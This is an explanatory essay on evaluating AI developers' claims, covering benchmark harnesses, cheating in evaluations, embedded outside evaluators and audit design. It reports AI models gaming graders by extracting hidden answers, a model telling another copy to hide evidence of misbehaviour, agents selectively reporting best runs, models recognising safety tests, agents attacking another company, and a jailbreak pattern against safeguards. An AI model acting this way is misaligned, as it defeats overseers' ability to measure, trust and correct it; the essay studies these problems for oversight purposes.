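Developers want customers to find their models useful and governments to find them safe, but the same ability can make a model both useful and dangerous. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reported that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. That result gives a government a reason to restrict the model and a security company a reason to apply for access.

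When AI developers warn that their models are dangerously powerful, some readers think they are being candid, because they know their models best and a warning can bring regulation, delay and lost sales. Ghaffary reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation and a slower pace of development, which would bind his own company too. Other readers see such warnings as marketing, because they also advertise how powerful the product is. New rules might also burden smaller competitors more than the company giving the warning.

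A company can sincerely fear its model and still profit from saying so. How much its warning should change a reader's mind depends on how often the developer of a harmless model would issue the same warning. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help with a serious cyberattack, and that a developer would warn of a real danger 90% of the time. If warnings reduce sales, the developer of a harmless model might issue one only 10% of the time, so a warning would raise the government's estimate to 79%. If warnings attract customers, that developer might issue one 60% of the time, and a warning would raise the estimate only to 39%.

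A warning is more convincing when the developer also gives something up. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A pause delays a developer while its competitors carry on, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a statement. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". A leader who discounts every warning won't be fooled by one meant as advertising, but he will also miss a true one, as China's leaders did in 1959.

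Developers sometimes publish results that favour a competitor. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) reported that a rival's model had come first on a test from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The test measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. An ordinary score can hide inconsistency, since a model that answers correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. DeepMind had little to gain from that ranking, except perhaps a reputation for fairness.

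### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all the games.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

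The table gives the score and the cost (to the nearest $100) at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
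| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. The harness clearly mattered more than the effort, because Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, and a best result tends to overstate performance. The overstatement is small here, since the worst result was 96.7%.

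The larger error came when people repeated Astra's score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely published comparison, which the outlet admits it also published, between that score and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, not 99.9%. Astra's score there was still eight times Sol's, but the comparison made a gap of 55 points look like one of 92.

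The most useful score depends on the decision. A company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own tools learns more from the Provider Adapter score, while someone comparing developers needs the Standard harness score. A regulator worried about how a model could be misused should look at the best result from any harness, because a user can change the harness without changing the model.

On its launch page, OpenAI claimed a score of 99.9% and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning it had reached the top of the scale. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had passed "our human action-efficiency baseline" on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The Japanese version of the page attributed the baseline to OpenAI, so a Japanese reader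 would credit OpenAI with ARC Prize's work. ARC Prize says the result does not show general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals that the real world lacks.

### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

Two test set-ups gave different scores on ARC-AGI-3. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the task. It got three very different figures from a single set of results.

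METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

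| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the five attempts that involved cheating, the rate is two out of five, or 40%, but it is based on half as much evidence. The model might have been able to solve some of those five tasks honestly, but the tester can't determine how many from any of these rates.

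Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first of METR's three estimates for Sol roughly level with an earlier Anthropic model and the last at nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but without a robust measurement of its own, it had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared.

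The size of this problem varies between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report of December 2026, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those rates may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, but when a model often games its tests, decision-makers have more reason to check how it achieved a good score.

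### Faulty tests and a changed model

Sometimes the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair jobs from real software projects, and a program marks each repair by running tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 jobs that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores.

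The 59.4% figure can mislead because OpenAI audited the jobs most likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 jobs, or 16% of the whole set. But if the tests for those 82 jobs rejected every correct repair, a model could legitimately score no more than about 84%, and a developer claiming 90% would need to explain how its model passed some of them. OpenAI also found faulty jobs in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, in another audit.

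A developer may also report results for a model that differs from the one it sells. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model, o3, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the o3 that customers could buy and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different version of the problem set. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI tested in December. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but customers who relied on OpenAI's December score would have bought a model that scored much lower in Epoch's test.

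FrontierMath no longer distinguishes between the best models. OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, a harder section added in 2025, and Epoch declared that tier saturated in September 2026. Epoch had fixed errors affecting 42% of the benchmark's problems that June, so the scores from 2024 and 2026 come from different versions of the benchmark.

### Figures that only the developer can produce

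Governments may care most about how much AI speeds up the development of AI, which no public benchmark measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks cannot show this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. Outsiders then have nothing to compare that evidence with.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the scale behind the figure. Epoch developed the scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records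 such as Slack messages.

The border between those two levels is a matter of judgment, and much of the work lies near it. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so about 64% was at level 3. If the rater moved one in ten of those level 3 tasks up a level, the index would rise from 26% to 32% even if Claude's work were unchanged. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

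It is also hard to say whether Anthropic would want the figure to be too high or too low. A high number might impress investors and support Amodei's call for a slower pace, but it might also bring restrictions. Even a perfectly accurate rating would measure who did the work, not how much the research sped up. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

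Work records are still better evidence than some of what Anthropic used before. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

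Anthropic published another figure that can seem small or large depending on how it is written. In August a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them, or one in 47,000. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. These figures don't include the harmful decisions that the monitor let through.

### AI agents as reporters

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps with little supervision. It might, for example, run experiments and write up the results. The agent is then the reporter, and the principal is the user, who may never look at the code or records behind the report.

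In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined papers from a public benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked all 135 submissions for integrity and passed only 21. Commentators tend to call such failures fabrication, so the researchers investigated whether the agents had invented their numbers.

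They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for each one in the agent's files. Of these, 45 were settings or text-extraction errors. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Another 47 appeared in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and only 6 had no source there. The agent may not have invented those 6, since it could have quoted them from earlier literature or calculated them without saving the result.

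| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was meant to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A time of 1.57 seconds |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program had already matched to a source, so 158 out of 211 makes the papers look better than they were. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. The two people who labelled the numbers were both on the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after one had revised four labels to fit the written rules. The result covers one benchmark, and other agents or subjects could give a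 different split.

An auditor who checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported ones. The researchers also changed the last digits of real results so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched a number in the files.

The stricter program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels beside it in the files. It certifies the number only if the match is good enough and better than the matches for ten slightly altered versions. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also correct, so a user should have a person check the uncertified claims rather than treat them as false. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model given the same evidence, accepted nearly all the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 that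 came from the wrong source.

The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, also graded its own papers and passed 11 of the 15, more than it passed for any other agent. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions and passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, although that difference could be chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first. So did the strict program, which uses no AI model and certified 76% of the numbers in the four Astra papers it checked. This suggests that AI judges may be better at ranking work than at measuring how much of it meets a standard, which is what Anthropic's 26% figure measures.

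Agents can also report selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an Epoch study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result and said little or nothing about the selection. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of doing this. Once the study's author removed selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. The best of many similar runs owes much of its lead to luck, so a user who sees only that run will mistake luck for progress.

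A model may also perform below its ability when tested, so a low score does not prove that it is weak. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since more serious scheming would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring.

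## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR based its judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol partly on benchmark scores and incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with almost as much access to an AI company's models, staff and records as an employee has, and could have looked for such incidents itself. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, but they have since agreed to very different terms.

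### What each level of access reveals

Readers of published results see only the tests that the developer chose to run and report, but outsiders with access to the finished model can run their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how well models break into simulated computer networks within a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. The institute therefore measured what the models could do with 100 million tokens, which may be well short of the most they could do.

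A finished model may refuse a dangerous task it could perform, so a low score can reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. An evaluator can measure the ability separately by testing a version without safeguards, but still needs the normal version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. When the institute's experts attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found one attack pattern that drew forbidden answers across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

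An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can miss evidence in its written reasoning that changes what a result means. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, tested whether GPT-5.5 would hide its ability if a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a safety test, compared with none of the control samples.

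An unsafe model could behave well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe models always pass and unsafe ones pass only the tests they recognise. If unsafe models recognise one test in ten, a safe model is ten times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises an evaluator's belief that the model is safe from 50% to 91%. If they recognise nine in ten, a safe model is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, and the belief rises from 50% to 53%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, which is why Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to be able to examine the model's internal workings.

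Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess the training run that produced the model. They would examine saved earlier versions of the model, the behaviour that training rewarded and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had shown that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over a user's instructions. A test of the finished model might detect that tendency but would not show when it began.

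Employees can tell an evaluator about problems that nobody has written down, such as Roy Woodruff's objections to the X-ray laser claims, which he raised only in conversation.

### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

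Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. On the same day the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its first condition rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company they examine. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, a conflict that neither company's press release mentioned, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

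Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They voluntarily promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This promise is weaker than Altman's, because an auditor can be independent and external without seeing what an employee sees.

Negotiations over the details were harder. Both companies sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic then became more open, and on 15 October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work. OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

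| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with six staff and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Test four claims about subversion, with six staff over four months | OpenAI approves which employees it can interview |
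| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | Cannot publish results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's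 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with doubts like Woodruff's therefore could not discuss them with the team without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

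Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors without being forced to. He also notes that its announcement cites the White House accord rather than Altman's earlier pledge. Transluce's six weeks start in early December 2026 and Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so the public will not learn either one's findings until 2027 at the earliest.

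### Who chooses and who pays

AI companies still decide which evaluators to admit. A company that can choose its evaluator has much the same advantage as the laboratory director who could choose his own radar test. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team. It has good reason to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this approval to keep out a persistent critic.

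Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and equipment. METR does not take payment from AI companies either, but it gets free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the people who understand the models have often worked with those who build them.

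The AI Evaluator Forum would forbid payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, and wants funding to continue after an unflattering report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a waiting period for people moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction.

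Both proposals leave the choice largely with the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. At the spending levels used in the paper, a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on AI would be $10 million to $50 million. The paper cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Under the proposal, a company could still threaten to leave a voluntary fund, but it could no longer reward or punish a particular assessor. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a similar arrangement.

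### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove material in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this clause could cover most of the evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets. Apollo's terms fall between the two. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because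 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

All three laboratories can say publicly that a restriction affected their work. If they couldn't, readers of a report with no finding on some danger would not know whether the evaluator had found nothing, the evaluator had run out of time, or the company's lawyers had removed the passage. Transluce will also list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

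The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because evaluators may work for several competitors. Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture for that reason, and METR's embedded team keeps its work from colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. But readers may need some of the secret information as evidence. Companies and evaluators often disagree over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, according to a person familiar with the negotiations.

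### Testing claims or searching for trouble

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that access does not guarantee that an evaluator will learn anything useful. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had access to the records, but there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

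Apollo's answer is to decide in advance what the evidence should settle. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. At OpenAI it will test whether:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- demanding tests fail to provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
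- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the answer to Apollo's fourth question, because a clean search is stronger evidence when the search is more likely to catch subversion. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and a search of the records finds no sign of it. If the search would catch 90% of such models, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance is still 15%.

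An evaluator who tests only the developer's stated claims may miss a danger that no claim covers. METR's planned work at OpenAI is more open-ended. OpenAI has fixed the training run and the conditions of access, but METR can set its own priorities within them and change its searches as it learns more. The two methods seem to complement each other, and OpenAI's use of both is a strength of its programme.

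In its playbook, OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to state the claim they are testing. The claim may be that a model has some ability, that its safeguards hold or that it outperforms another model. Evaluators should then report how they checked for distortions such as cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. But the playbook does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, the subject of most of the embedded work.

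Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more internal information and assess the company as a whole, including models used only internally. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out a significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet, so readers of even a good audit today have to trust that the company did not stage what the auditors saw. An audit's conclusion also expires when the model or its safeguards change, so auditors should state the conditions under which it holds.

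Some researchers doubt that the science of evaluation can support even modest conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute considers it too immature for evaluations to certify a system as safe, though it values them as an independent check on companies' claims. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings of a test. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Testing is also getting more expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a hacking benchmark on which evaluating several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits.

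### After a bad finding

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report, including results on unreleased models that the public won't see. But Transluce's published terms do not specify how OpenAI must respond to an alarming report. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and give them direct contact with the board, but also do not require the company to act. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions about development.

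Pressure to act would then have to come from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. They add that the law would have to make developers clearly liable for harm, since otherwise a company has less reason to seek either insurance or an audit.

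Courts may also play a part. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to answer a damaging report, but it could also make companies more reluctant to let evaluators write one.

### What the law requires

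Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the model's release, but SecureBio got four. According to the standard that SecureBio follows in its disclosures, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and published the shortfall, but could not make OpenAI delay the release.

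Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no such law existed, and that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires independent assessments in some cases, but developers choose whether to sign it. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

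Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on an evaluator the company chose. It can fine a developer that refuses access, but it will still need expertise and enough time to finish the evaluation before the developer replaces the model.

### How states could check one another

A government cannot fine a foreign state for refusing access. AI development, like work on the X-ray laser, is hard to observe from outside, but it needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

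*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how two countries could check that neither was training a model above an agreed size. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. The operator would record what the chips did, and inspectors would re-run part of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted.

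Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 6.8 million, only 400,000 remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. But five such data centres would together have 2 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small centres.

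Checking what a model can do is harder. Each country would have to be sure that the other had presented the right model, and that the test would measure what it was supposed to without exposing either side's secrets. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data inside. This area could confirm that the model being tested was the one the country was using, not a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and that most of the methods they describe need years of research. Interviews and whistleblower protections could start much sooner, and they can help check almost any claim about a model or how a country developed it.

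## Conditions under which reports have proved reliable

Inspectors and embedded evaluators help a principal by getting closer to the capability in question. Where nobody can get that close, a principal can still change how reporters gather evidence, present it and answer for it. Good experimental evidence supports some of these changes, while others rest mostly on theory and a few cases.

### Evidence the reporter can hand over

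In the cheap-talk model, the laboratory director could offer the minister only his word. He can credibly tell the minister much more if he has a certified test result, which he can show or withhold but can't forge.

Suppose again that a radar's quality lies between 0 and 1, and that the minister at first assumes a director who shows nothing has an average radar, at 0.5. Every director with a better radar will show his result, because it gets him more money. The silent directors then have radars between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Once the minister realises this, directors with radars between 0.25 and 0.5 also gain by showing their results, and the average among the silent falls to 0.125. This continues until only the director with the worst radar has nothing to gain by showing his result.

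*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) use this reasoning to show that a buyer should assume a seller who discloses nothing has the worst possible product. The size of the reporter's bias does not affect this result. In the cheap-talk example, the minister learned nothing at a bias of 0.25, but here she learns the truth from any director who prefers more money to less.

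Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback.

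A minister who makes this mistake gives directors a reason to keep quiet. If she assumes that a silent director's radar scores 0.3, every director whose radar scores lower will withhold his result, and she will overrate those radars by 0.15 on average. She could learn to judge silence better by finding out later what the withheld results were. Few decision-makers get this feedback, because withheld results usually stay hidden. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

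But some reporters are silent because they have nothing to show. If one director in five never ran a test and can't prove that he didn't, directors with poor results can stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones. The minister should then value a silent director's radar at about 0.31, and every director with a result below that will stay silent. Iraq was in a similar position in 2002, when it had little proof that it had destroyed its weapons.

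Secrecy also lets a director hide poor results. If showing a result costs him the equivalent of 0.1 in budget, perhaps because rivals will learn from it, he will show it only if his radar is better than 0.2.

Decision-makers must also know which results exist. If a corps commander knows in advance that his division will hold ten gunnery trials and it reports only four results, he can count the other six as failures. For the same reason, medical journals publish clinical trial results only if the researchers registered the trial before enrolling the first patient.

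### Reporters with opposed interests

A second reporter who wants the project cancelled can make up for the minister's lack of scepticism. The director shows her every good result and his opponent shows her every bad one, so she sees them all without having to guess what either left out. This works only if the opponent has access to the same tests.

Opposing biases also help when the reporters can't prove what they say. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) models two fully informed experts who advise a decision-maker one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting them both is no better than consulting the less biased one alone. She always gains from hearing both when their biases are opposed, and a round of rebuttals can lead them to reveal everything they know. A panel like Team B, whose organisers picked people with a known view, can't provide that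 opposition among its own members.

Opposed reporters may also work harder than a neutral one. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole consider an investigator whom a decision-maker can reward only according to what she decides. Suppose a project will continue unchanged unless somebody finds a good reason to expand or cancel it, and the investigator earns a bonus only if his work leads to a change. Once he has found a reason to expand the project, he won't look for a reason to cancel it, because the two would offset each other and cost him the bonus. Two investigators, one paid for an expansion and the other for a cancellation, will each search hard for reasons that support their own side.

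A minister learns most about a device when a supporter and a critic agree. In an invented example, the supporter says "it works" about every device that works and 60% of those that don't. The critic says it about 40% of the devices that work and 5% of those that don't. The minister initially thinks the device is 50% likely to work, and the two reporters' errors are independent.

| What she hears | Her belief that the device works |
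|---|---|
| One supporter says it works | 63% |
| Two supporters say it works, independently | 74% |
| A supporter and a critic both say it works | 93% |
| The supporter says it works, the critic says it fails | 51% |

A second supporter who has copied the first adds no evidence, as with Curveball's story. The last row, where the two reporters disagree, is the most common outcome and occurs about six times in ten. Their disagreement barely changes her confidence in the claim, but she learns from it which point to investigate. She loses that information if she asks for a single agreed figure, as Richard Helms did with the rival counts of the Viet Cong.

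There is less evidence from real organisations than there is theory. *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (Wagstaff, 2017) uses formal models and American records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to study when senior officers could rely on what their subordinates said about one another. Wagstaff found that leaders judged subordinates better when they were easy to replace. When a subordinate is hard to replace, a leader is less willing to act on a complaint, which affects whether other subordinates tell him the truth. Subordinates may also lie, for example to shift the blame for a defeat or to get a competitor fired. Leaders also had to trade off less precise information about many subordinates against more precise information about a few.

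Hearing from both a supporter and a critic no longer helps if the two collude. If they deal with each other for years, they can agree to overlook each other's weak points. They may also share an interest that the decision-maker has missed, as when two armed services compete for money but both gain if the enemy looks strong.

### Forecasts that somebody scores

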